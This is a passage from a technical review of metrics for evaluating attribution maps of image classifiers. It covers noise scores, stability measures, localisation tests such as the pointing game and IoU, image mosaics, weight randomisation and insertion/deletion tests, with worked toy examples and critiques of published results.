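The sum runs over the $n$ cells $c$ that have all eight neighbours, so it excludes the edge of the map. $R_c$ is the sum of the cell and its neighbours, each multiplied by its weight in $S$. The weights sum to zero, so $R_c$ is zero on a flat area or an even slope. Their squares sum to 36, so dividing by 36 makes $\sigma^2$ equal the variance on a map of pure random noise.

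A 4×4 map has four cells with a full set of neighbours. In toy map A, where the four high cells form a block in the centre, the filter gives 4 at each of these positions. The variance is therefore $4 \times 4^2 / 144 = 0.44$. In map B, where the high cells are separate, the filter gives 16 or −16 at each of these positions, so the variance is $4 \times 16^2 / 144 = 7.11$. Map B has 16 times as much noise by this measure, although both maps have a Gini index of 0.75 and a normalised entropy of 0.5.

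The filter responds to rapid alternation whether or not it is random. Shuffling the cells of map A at random gives an average variance of 3.2, less than half that of map B, whose high cells form a regular pattern. The filter also misses some alternation, such as bright and dark vertical stripes, which give a variance of 0 because each column is constant and the weights in each column of the filter sum to zero.

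The patch-based estimator looks for structure that recurs across the map. It has four steps:

1. Cut the map into patches that do not overlap, and treat each patch as a list of numbers.
2. Compute how these numbers vary together, and find the principal directions of variation. The eigenvalue of a direction is the variance along it.
3. Remove the largest eigenvalue repeatedly until the mean of the remaining ones equals their median.
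4. Take that mean as the noise variance.

The method works because structure puts most of its variance into a few directions, while random noise spreads evenly over all directions. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their mean is 3 and their median is 1.1. Removing the 9 gives a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.05. Removing the 3 as well makes both equal to 1.0, which is the noise estimate.

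For both estimators, Myana and colleagues report $-\log_{10}(\sigma^2)$, so a higher score means less noise and each extra point means a tenfold lower variance.

### Three measures of stability

Let $e_x$ be the attribution map for the input $x$, and let $x'$ range over inputs in which no value differs from $x$ by more than $r$. Myana and colleagues use three existing measures, for all of which lower is better:

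$$\text{max sensitivity} = \max_{x'} \|e_x - e_{x'}\|$$

$$\text{local Lipschitz constant} = \max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

$$\text{relative input stability} = \max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\| \,/\, \|e_x\|}{\|x - x'\| \,/\, \|x\|}$$

Max sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map when the input changes slightly. The local Lipschitz constant divides the change in the map by the change in the input. Relative input stability divides the proportional changes instead, so it has no units.

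Suppose moving an input of length 10 by 0.5 lowers one of the high cells of map A from 4 to 2. The map changes by 2, and its original length is $\sqrt{4 \times 4^2} = 8$. If no other nearby input gives a higher value for any of the following measures, max sensitivity is 2, the local Lipschitz constant is $2/0.5 = 4$, and relative input stability is $(2/8)/(0.5/10) = 5$.

Nobody can check every nearby input, so Myana and colleagues tried 50 random ones for each of 100 images, with $r = 0.1$. For a method that takes 200 steps per map, this requires about a million passes through the network. They propose a noise score as a substitute that needs less computation, since it requires only one map per image.

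### Does the noise score predict stability?

To test the substitute, Myana and colleagues compared six methods on six ImageNet models. One of the methods is their own, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). Like Integrated Gradients, it moves from a black image to the input in small steps. At each step it divides the change in the output among the input values according to the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

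where $g_i$ is the gradient for input value $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal. The other methods were Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three variants of Integrated Gradients. Guided and Blur Integrated Gradients change the path, and Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) weights the pixels by their squared gradients.

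The table gives the rank correlations between the noise scores and the stability measures, shown as a range where the two noise estimators differ. A positive value means less noisy maps tended to be more stable.

| Combinations of method and model | Max sensitivity | Local Lipschitz constant | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.52–0.55 |
| The 30 without ERIG | 0.84–0.87 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.17–0.23 |

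The first two columns provide little separate evidence. In an image with 150,528 values, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, about 22.4 for this choice of $r$. The local Lipschitz constant is then max sensitivity divided by 22.4, and the published ResNet101 results match this ratio for every method, up to rounding.

The size of the scores is another explanation for those high correlations. Dividing every score in a map by 100 divides the noise variance by 10,000, which adds 4 to the noise score. It also divides max sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant by 100. If the maps of six methods differed only by such a factor, all three measures would rank the methods in the same order, with a perfect correlation, even though the maps would look identical when drawn. Relative input stability is the only one of the four measures that is unaffected by this factor, and its correlation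 with the noise scores is weak when ERIG is excluded.

The results for ResNet101 show how much the ranking depends on the measure.

| Method | Noise score, filter (higher is better) | Max sensitivity (lower is better) | Relative input stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 16.8 | 0.000086 | 1.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 9.4 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 8.0 | 0.372 | 88.4 |
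| Blur Integrated Gradients | 6.6 | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.6 | 0.687 | 30.3 |

SmoothGrad has the second-best noise score and the worst relative input stability. Blur Integrated Gradients is nearly last for noise but second for relative input stability.

Across the six models, ERIG's noise scores were 6.7 to 10.5 points above the next best, which means its noise variance was about 5 million to 30 billion times lower. Much of this gap probably reflects the size of the attributions. ERIG's weights sum to 1, so when they are nearly equal, each of the 150,528 input values gets less than a hundred-thousandth of the change in the output.

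In other experiments in the same paper, a better noise score came with worse stability. In one, Myana and colleagues let the temperature fall along the path instead of keeping it constant. On ResNet101, this raised the noise score from 16.8 to 19.8 but made max sensitivity about 700 times worse. In another, they tried twelve baselines for the model EVA-02. The one with the best noise score, 24.6, had the worst relative input stability, at 47.5 compared with 1.6 for a black image.

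The noise score also rose steadily as the temperature increased, although the maps became less informative beyond a temperature of about 3. This is expected, because at a very high temperature every pixel gets the same value, and a constant map has no noise. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful map, and advise using the noise score alongside other measures.

### Normalising before measuring

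Both problems go away if one standardises each map (subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation) before applying the filter.

| Map | Variance from the filter | Noise score | Noise score after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| A divided by 100 | 0.000044 | 4.35 | 0.83 |
| B | 7.11 | −0.85 | −0.37 |
| C (constant) | 0 | infinite | undefined |

After standardisation, a large map of pure random noise scores about 0, which serves as a reference point. A constant map has a standard deviation of 0, so it has no score and cannot rank first.

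Scaling each map to run from 0 to 1, a common alternative, is less safe than standardising because it depends on the two most extreme cells. For example, if a 224×224 map of pure noise gains one stray cell 100 times as high as the typical noise, scaling squeezes all the other cells together and cuts the measured noise variance by a factor of about 100, while standardising leaves it almost unchanged.

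Relative input stability needs the same treatment. It is divided by the length of the map, so changing the map's units doesn't affect it, but adding a constant does. Adding 10 to every cell of map A raises its length from 8 to 44.5, and in the earlier example this improves relative input stability from 5 to 0.9, even though the constant carries no information about which pixels matter. ERIG's weights are close to equal over parts of the path, so its maps may contain such a constant, and its lead on this measure may also be partly an artefact.

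For two standardised maps with $d$ cells, the squared distance is $2d(1 - r)$, where $r$ is their Pearson correlation. Researchers can therefore report the correlation between the maps before and after the perturbation, which is easier to interpret than the distance.

A concentrated attribution map can still be noisy, so a concentration measure cannot replace a noise score. Myana and colleagues found that IDGI ranked first by Gini index on five of the six models, although IDGI's maps overlapped least with the marked objects on all six. They attribute the high Gini index to a few isolated, extremely large scores, with fine speckle remaining around them. ERIG ranked first by normalised entropy on every model, but they computed the two measures from different renderings of the maps, which may explain some of the disagreement.

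The low overlap is partly due to how they measured it. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and selected the cells above a series of thresholds, so they selected very little of any map with a few extreme cells. If they selected 100 pixels, all inside an object of 10,000 pixels, the overlap would be only 1 per cent.

### Stability when the prediction is unchanged

If a perturbation changes the classifier's prediction from husky to shih-tzu, a faithful map of the predicted class should change too. A stability measure that includes such cases gives good methods worse scores than methods whose maps don't respond to changes in the model's output.

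*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) presents a benchmark that alters each image in five ways: rotating it by 15 degrees, shifting it by 20 pixels, increasing its brightness by 50 per cent, adding noise, and applying strong JPEG compression. It compares the attribution maps for the original and altered images only if the top predicted class stays the same. It also reports the retention rate, which is the share of images for which this holds.

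The suite compares the two maps with three measures and averages the results into one score. The first, structural similarity, compares the maps' means, variances and covariance within small windows. The second is Spearman's rank correlation. The third finds the positions of the 100 highest values in each map, then divides the number of positions the two sets share by the number that appear in either.

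Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four methods on four architectures and three datasets, with about 70,000 images in all. The table gives the averages for ImageNet. GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that samples gradients.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Rank correlation, original scale | Overlap of top 100 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
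| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The suite rescales the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated maps score 0.5. Three of the four methods scored about 0.6, which looks moderate but means they hardly preserved the ranking.

The overlap of the top 100 is misleading for LIME. LIME divided each image into about 100 patches and gave every pixel in a patch the same score. With three colour channels, an average patch contains about 1,500 tied values, so how the program breaks ties determines which 100 it selects.

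Grad-CAM had the highest combined score in all 12 pairings of dataset and architecture. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse 7×7 grid absorbs small changes. The comparison does not show whether Integrated Gradients would be as stable at that resolution.

Rotation lowered the stability scores more than added noise did, but this result needs to be corrected for the movement of the image. When a photograph is rotated by 15 degrees, an object 80 pixels from the centre moves by about 21 pixels, and a correct map moves with it. The paper notes that rotation breaks the alignment of the two maps but describes no step that rotates the second map back. Without that step, a map that always marked the same spot in the centre would have received a perfect stability score.

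The published retention rates are also inconsistent. Averaged over models and datasets, the share of predictions that survived was 34.5 per cent for added noise, 30.9 per cent for rotation, 1.0 per cent for compression, 0.8 per cent for the change in brightness and 0.1 per cent for the shift. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3 per cent, but it would be only 41 per cent even if ImageNet had the highest reported rate for each of the five changes. The smallest group of retained images reportedly contains 553, but even the highest reported rate for the shift, 0.6 per cent, would leave only 240 of ImageNet's 40,000 images.

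The other two datasets add little because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks on them. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they replaced the output layer with a new one that had apparently learned nothing, so the maps explain that layer's output. Grad-CAM also came first on COCO, which suggests that its stability has little to do with what the network has learned. The design of the suite is worth copying, but its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

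Kowsar and colleagues reached a different result for Grad-CAM. On a vision transformer, its max sensitivity was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging. They scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which may have favoured the second method because a few extreme cells compress the rest of a map into a narrow range, where values can change little. Grad-CAM's smooth maps use more of the range, so their values can change more.

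Random perturbations can miss the worst case, so Myana and colleagues also searched for the perturbation that changed the map most without changing the predicted class. On ResNet101, relative input stability for Integrated Gradients rose from 30 under random perturbations to 117 under this search, while ERIG's stayed at about 1. Across the six models, ERIG scored between 1 and 14, while Integrated Gradients and IDGI scored between 40 and 117.

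Requiring a noisy copy of an image to keep the same top class is a weak condition, since the model's confidence could still fall from 0.95 to 0.40. In the hypothetical study, a stricter rule would keep a copy only if the predicted class stays the same and its probability changes by less than 0.05. Whether a copy passes depends only on the model, so every attribution method is tested on the same copies for a given model. To compare models, the study should use only the copies that pass for all of them. It should report the share of copies kept alongside the average correlation between maps, and run the edge detector on the same copies to show how much a map changes only because the image did.

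## Checking where the peaks fall

A map can be sharp, stable, free of speckle and high in peak focus, and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Localisation measures check for this by comparing the map with a region that someone has marked, usually with a box or an outline.

### Four measures

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest-valued cell in each map. A map scores a hit if that cell lies in the marked region. Accuracy is the share of hits, calculated for each object category and then averaged. The paper widened every region by 15 pixels to compare maps only seven cells across more fairly with finer ones.

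The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses every cell. For non-negative scores $s_i$ and a marked region $G$, it is the share of the total score that falls inside the region:

$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, both versions remain in common use.

The other two measures usually need a threshold. Let $T$ be the set of cells that score above it. Intersection over union, or overlap, divides the number of cells in both $T$ and $G$ by the number in either:

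$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T \cup G|}$$

Hausdorff distance finds the cell of $T$ that is furthest from the region and the cell of the region that is furthest from $T$, and takes the larger of the two distances:

$$\text{HD} = \max\Big(\max_{t \in T} \min_{g \in G} d(t, g),\ \max_{g \in G} \min_{t \in T} d(t, g)\Big)$$

| Measure | Question | Shape of map it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Is the highest cell in the region? | Any map with its peak on the object, whatever the other cells contain |
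| Energy score | How much of the total score is in the region? | A map with little or nothing outside the region, even if it covers only part of the object |
| Overlap | Do the selected cells match the region? | A solid patch of the same size as the region |
| Hausdorff distance | How far apart are the worst-matched cells? | A map that covers the whole region and has no stray cells |

Suppose someone marks the central 2×2 block of the toy maps from the first section. Map A has all four of its high cells in that block, while map B has one inside and three outside. For the last two measures, $T$ is each map's four high cells.

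| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | Four-way tie |
| Energy score | 1 | 0.25 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.14 |
| Hausdorff distance (lower is better) | 0 | 1.41 |

Map B has no single highest cell. A program that reads row by row and takes the first maximum would pick row 2, column 2, and record a hit, while one that takes the last maximum would record a miss. With random tie-breaking, the expected score is 0.25. The energy score is also 0.25, which is what a completely flat map would get because the block covers a quarter of the image.

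A stray cell with the value 4 in the corner of map A would lower the map's overlap and energy score only to 0.8, but would raise its Hausdorff distance to 1.41, as bad as map B's. Adding 1 to every cell of the original map A would lower the energy score to 0.63 and leave the pointing game result unchanged.

*G-CAME* (2023) compares its own method for object detectors with D-RISE, a version of RISE. The highest cell of D-RISE's maps was in the correct box 86 per cent of the time, but the box held only 18.4 per cent of the total score. For G-CAME the figures were 98 per cent and over 65 per cent, which the paper presents as evidence of less noise. The large gap in the energy score (the share of the total inside the box) may come from the way RISE averages random masks, which tends to leave some positive score everywhere. This smooth background lowers the energy score even when the map has no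 speckle.

Always pointing at the centre of the image is a hard control to beat in the pointing game. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, it scored 69.5 per cent, slightly more than the 68.1 per cent LRP scored on one of the networks in the 2016 experiments. Even on a harder subset, where the objects were small and the image contained at least one other category, the control scored 42.6 per cent and LRP scored 41.3 per cent.

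The same experiments show that a method can be better than another at pointing but worse at overlap. Excitation backprop, the paper's own method, has a contrastive version that subtracts the map for "not this class". With GoogleNet on the VOC photographs, the contrastive version pointed correctly 85.1 per cent of the time and the plain version 79.3 per cent. In a separate test on ImageNet, a box was drawn around each map's high scores, and an overlap below 0.5 with the marked box counted as an error. The contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0 per cent and the plain version 38.7 per cent. The subtraction probably leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, which is enough to point correctly but too small for a good box.

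*CAMERAS* (2021) criticises the pointing game for considering only the map's maximum, and suggests that the crude maps of early methods influenced the game's design. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version that counts every cell above a threshold as a hit or a miss. The paper's own method ranked first when the selected cells held at least 67 per cent of the map's total, so its first place depends on the threshold.

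### Scoring at every threshold

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* measured how much the threshold matters for overlap. It applied seven methods to a ResNet-18 that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or not, using 500 images with outlined lesions. It scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and computed the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Its remedy for threshold bias is to report the area under the resulting curve:

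$$\text{AUC-IoU} = \int_{0.05}^{0.95} \text{IoU}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The table gives the results for five of the methods. The other two, both variants of Integrated Gradients, ranked fifth or sixth in every column. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
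| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at the lowest of these thresholds, second at the middle one and first at the highest. Its score is the same at all three, which suggests that its maps contained only two values, so every threshold selected the same patches. It rises in the ranking because the other methods select fewer cells as the threshold increases.

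The paper's claim that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points rests on the scores of plain Integrated Gradients, which ranks last in every column. Its AUC-IoU is 33 per cent below its overlap at a threshold of 0.3 and 203 per cent above its overlap at 0.7, so the figure reflects differences in score, not a change in rank. The paper also reports that LIME's AUC-IoU is 10 per cent below its overlap at each threshold, but this is because the integral covers a range of 0.9, which reduces a constant score by a tenth.

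AUC-IoU removes the need to pick one threshold, but it still depends on how the map is scaled. If one of the four high cells in map A rose from 4 to 18, the other three would fall to 0.22 on the scaled map, below most thresholds. The AUC-IoU would drop from 0.9 to 0.36, even though the same four cells would still be high and the energy score would still be 1. Selecting a fixed share of the cells, such as the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent, avoids this problem because it depends only on how the cells rank by value.

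Overlap also depends on the size of the object. Grad-CAM's AUC-IoU rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, and the paper concludes that users should consider lesion size when choosing a method. Some of this rise would occur by chance. A random map that selects half the pixels has an overlap of about 0.07 with a lesion covering 7 per cent of the image, and about 0.12 with one covering 14 per cent. The experiment had no control maps to show how much of the rise was due to chance. It also used only one model and one dataset.

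### Changing the marking as well as the threshold

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, varied the threshold, the measure and the way of marking the region together. They began by describing the shapes of maps from 15 attribution methods with two numbers, both computed from the tenth of the cells with the highest absolute scores. Call this set $S$ and its edge cells $\partial S$. The boundary mass ratio is the share of the retained score on the edge:

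$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \partial S} |s_i|}{\sum_{i \in S} |s_i|}$$

For local entropy, they cut the map into $K$ patches, each 16×16 pixels in flat images, and measure how evenly the retained score is spread within each one:

$$\text{LE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} H_k, \qquad H_k = -\frac{\sum_i \pi_{k,i} \ln \pi_{k,i}}{\ln n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of retained cells in patch $k$, and $\pi_{k,i}$ is cell $i$'s share of that patch's score. Patches with fewer than two retained cells count as 0.

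Suppose all retained cells in a 224×224 map have equal scores. If they form one solid square, the boundary mass ratio is about 0.06 and the local entropy is below 0.2. If they are scattered at random, both values are close to 1. Karagoz and colleagues interpret high local entropy as a sign of noise, but a patch filled with equal scores also has an entropy of 1. In this example, the difference in local entropy comes entirely from how many patches contain retained cells.

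They use these two numbers to distinguish compact regions, boundaries, broad spreads and scattered fragments. Grad-CAM and its relatives consistently produced compact regions. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, produced shapes between broad spreads and scattered fragments. The type of shape Integrated Gradients produced depended on the dataset. Karagoz and colleagues chose to score Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients to cover a range of shapes.

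They used four datasets: flat images of simple shapes, three-dimensional volumes of simple shapes, brain MRI slices, and lung CT scans. They derived four markings from each outlined region: the full region, its boundary, a box around it, and a small point inside it. They then applied the four measures from the start of this section twice, once to the highest tenth of each map's cells and once without a threshold. Without a threshold, their pointing game raises the scores to a power before computing the energy score, so that high cells count more, and their Hausdorff distance sums distances weighted by the scores. Halving every score would halve this distance, so the comparison is fair only if all maps have the same total.

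For each method, they ranked the four markings by average score, once with thresholds and once without, and compared the two rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Averaged over the four methods, $\tau$ was 0.67 on the flat shapes, 0.42 on both the volumes and the brain scans, and −0.17 on the lung scans. The top-ranked marking changed for one of the four methods on the flat shapes and for three on the lung scans.

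Four markings form six pairs, so 0.67 means one pair was reversed on average, and −0.17 means 3.5 were. Unrelated rankings would average 0, and with only four methods, −0.17 could easily occur by chance. Only 50 lung scans had marked regions, and some markings were almost tied. For Integrated Gradients without thresholds, the three highest averages were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.44.

These values of $\tau$ describe the order of the markings, not of the methods. For each marking, the published scores of the four methods add up to zero, so a score shows how a method did relative to the other three. A high score for Grad-CAM with boxes means Grad-CAM beat the others by a wide margin on that marking. Adding a fifth method could change the order of the markings. The published scores still rank the methods within one marking. With the full region marked, the rankings are as follows.

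| Dataset | Without thresholds | Highest tenth only |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients | The same |
| Volumes of shapes | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients |
| Brain scans | Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
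| Lung scans | Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM | Plain gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients |

Applying thresholds changes which method scores best on the volumes and the brain scans. The margins are large on the brain scans, where Guided Grad-CAM scores 1.23 and Grad-CAM 0.14 without thresholds, but Guided Grad-CAM scores 0.29 and Grad-CAM 1.21 with them.

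The averages with thresholds also count one property twice. If every map keeps a tenth of its cells, overlap and the energy score both depend only on how many of those cells lie in the region, so they rank the methods identically for any one image. Karagoz and colleagues dropped a fifth measure because it was the exact complement of the energy score, but they kept both overlap and the energy score.

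They also varied the share of cells kept, from 1 to 100 per cent. Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive to this change and the pointing game was the least. By the published formula, the pointing game score should not change, because the highest cell is always kept. Yet in several brain-scan results the score did not settle until 15 to 30 per cent of the cells were kept, so the program may differ from the formula.

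Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the shape of the map, such as overlap for compact maps and point-based or energy-based measures for diffuse ones. This is reasonable for describing a single method, but in a comparison it would give each method the measure that favours it. A comparative study should instead choose the marking and the measure to suit the decision the study informs, and apply them to every method. Karagoz and colleagues also advise reporting scores with and without thresholds, which does suit a comparison.

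### Image mosaics

Testing on mosaics removes the need to outline objects. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021), Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put four photographs in a 2×2 grid, two from the target class and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target tiles. Random attributions score 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 in the grid test by Rao and colleagues, which has only one target tile.

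The photographs are unaltered, so only the seams between tiles differ from the training images. The score also doesn't assume where the evidence lies within a tile. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a map that highlights the snow in the husky tiles gets full credit. A map that always highlights the centre of the mosaic covers all four tiles equally and scores 0.5, so it loses the advantage it has on ordinary photographs.

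Arias-Duart and colleagues compared six methods on three architectures and found LRP and Grad-CAM consistently reliable. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave much the same map whichever class they were explaining. In a test with 2,812 mosaics per arrangement, Grad-CAM tended to score higher when the two target tiles were side by side than when they were diagonal. One likely reason is that a coarse map spills over the edges of a tile, and some of the spill lands on the other target when the two are neighbours. Random placement evens this out across methods.

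*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) re-examined the score and extended it to negative attribution. It treats positive scores on target tiles and negative scores on other tiles as correct, and the reverse as errors. If a map's positive scores total 6 on the target tiles and 2 on the others, and its negative scores total −1 on each, the Focus score is 6/8 = 0.75. Specificity, the correct share of all attribution on the other tiles, is 1/3. Specificity penalises methods that rarely give negative scores, even though a photograph of a car may contribute nothing to "cat" rather than count against it.

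Fresz and colleagues also tested whether the Focus score ranks methods consistently across mosaics. They used Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if every mosaic gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. For ResNet-50, $\alpha$ was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, $\alpha$ stayed below 0.6. Different measures usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them.

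A mosaic score depends on the model as well as the attribution method. On mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog, the Focus score was much lower than on the cats and cars. If a network uses features that both breeds share, a faithful map will also highlight tiles of the wrong breed. Rao and colleagues' version with disconnected inputs rules this out by design. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could score perfectly by putting all its attribution on one pixel of a target tile, so a study should report the Focus score with the concentration measures.

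### When a peak outside the object is correct

A box around an object shows where the object is, but the model may rely on something else. The 2016 paper that introduced the pointing game treats a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet as a typical failure, explaining that faucets often appear with sinks. If the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the peak is in the right place and a map centred on the basin would be wrong. Arias-Duart and colleagues raise the same objection to marked regions.

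Defenders of localisation measures can reply that some uses require maps to match people's expectations, which is what these measures test. Karagoz and colleagues describe the scores as a scalable proxy for agreement with expert annotations, and state that a high score does not establish faithfulness. If a hospital uses maps to direct radiologists to a suspected lesion, a peak on a text label in the corner of the X-ray does not help them, even if the classifier relied on the label. Software that turns maps into boxes around objects also needs maps that fall on the objects.

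The developers in the hypothetical study need maps that reveal when a classifier relies on something outside the marked region, and ranking methods by their energy score inside that region would penalise those maps. For the photographs, the study should compare methods on mosaics of clearly different classes. Mosaics suit the X-rays less well, since healthy and collapsed lungs look alike over most of the image. The study can still report the energy score inside the marked regions for each network, as a possible sign of what that network relies on and not as a grade for the method.

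## Testing whether a sharp, clean map reflects the model

Measures of sharpness, noise and localisation do not show that a map depends on what the model has learned. Testing faithfulness means changing the network's weights or the image and checking whether the map and the output respond as they should.

### Randomising the weights

The simplest test keeps the photograph and the architecture but replaces the trained weights with random ones. The new network has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes cannot have depended much on training. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018, replacing the weights layer by layer from the output back to the input. Some methods gave similar maps for trained and randomised networks. One was Guided Backpropagation, which also gives some of the sharpest maps.

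In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) ran the test on a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. When they randomised the classifier and the last of the network's four stages, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform, with no trace of the hand. The first three stages kept their trained weights, so the result shows only that the maps depend on the last stage and the classifier. Ahmed and Syfullah judged the change by eye and gave no similarity score.

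A similarity score is open to three objections. The first is that it can depend on whether the signs of the scores are kept. If the trained network's map has the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) and the randomised network's has (−4, 3, −2, 1), the rank correlation is −1 with signs and 1 without them. A study that kept the signs would report a complete reversal, while one that ignored them would report no change.

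The second objection is that two maps of the same photograph can be similar for reasons unrelated to the weights. A method that multiplies gradients by pixel values can keep the photograph's outlines whatever the network has learned. Randomising the network twice with different seeds and comparing the two resulting maps shows how much similarity this causes. The trained network's map should be no more similar to a randomised network's map than the two randomised networks' maps are to each other.

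Noise also makes a method look good, because a noisy map has a low correlation with almost anything. Suppose method $a$'s original maps have a correlation of 0.20 with its maps after a tiny change to the image, and 0.10 with its maps after randomisation. For method $b$, these correlations are 0.95 and 0.25. Method $a$ has the lower correlation after randomisation, but that is only a drop of half from 0.20, while method $b$'s correlation drops by about three quarters. A study should therefore report both correlations. Random scores pass the test perfectly, so passing it rules out only one kind of failure.

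### Sensitivity consistency

Randomisation changes whole layers at once. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposes a finer test that switches off random groups of weights and checks whether the groups that matter to the prediction also matter to the map. For each layer it works as follows:

1. Switch off random sets of weight groups 10,000 times. In a convolutional layer, one group is all the weights that produce one output channel.
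2. Each time, record how far the model's confidence moves and how well the new map correlates with the original.
3. From these records, compute how sensitive the prediction is to each group, and separately how sensitive the map is.
4. Take the rank correlation between the two lists.

A score of 1 means that the prediction and the map are sensitive to the same groups in the same order, and a random map should score about 0. On a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients scored 0.32, Guided Backpropagation 0.29 and Grad-CAM 0.14. On a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, Integrated Gradients fell by 0.25 to about 0.07, and LRP fell to the level of random maps. Only DeepLift, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network, stayed above 0.1.

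The same procedure works on the image, using patches of pixels instead of weight groups. LRP's score fell from 0.61 on the digits to −0.01 on the small photographs, while DeepLift still scored 0.35.

These low scores do not prove that the maps are wrong. For a linear model, the plain-gradient map consists of the model's weights, so it is exactly right and stays the same whichever patches one hides. Every patch therefore affects the map equally, apart from sampling error, which leaves no pattern to match with the prediction even though the map is correct. Tan also acknowledges that switching off features or weights can take the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

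Twenty-one participants rated how well each method's maps for a vision transformer conveyed the basis of the prediction. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM had the higher ratings and the higher consistency scores. The participants could not see what the network had used, so their ratings are evidence of how plausible the maps looked, though Tan reads the result as support for the measure.

### Insertion and deletion

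Instead of changing the weights, insertion and deletion tests change the image. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, describe the usual form of the insertion test:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start from a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Restore the pixels in that order, a small group at a time, and record the probability of the class being explained after each group.
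4. Compute the area under the resulting curve.

A deletion test starts from the original photograph and blacks out the pixels in the same order. A faithful map should give a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve.

Suppose a photograph of a husky has four patches, with scores of 8, 4, 3 and 1.

| Patches restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
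| Probability of "husky" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The averages of neighbouring values are 0.30, 0.60, 0.775 and 0.875, and their mean gives an area of 0.64. If each patch has the same effect whatever else is visible, and blacking out a patch has the same effect as blurring it, deletion gives 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, with an area of 0.36. Random orders average 0.50 on both tests, so the map beats that average by 0.14 on each.

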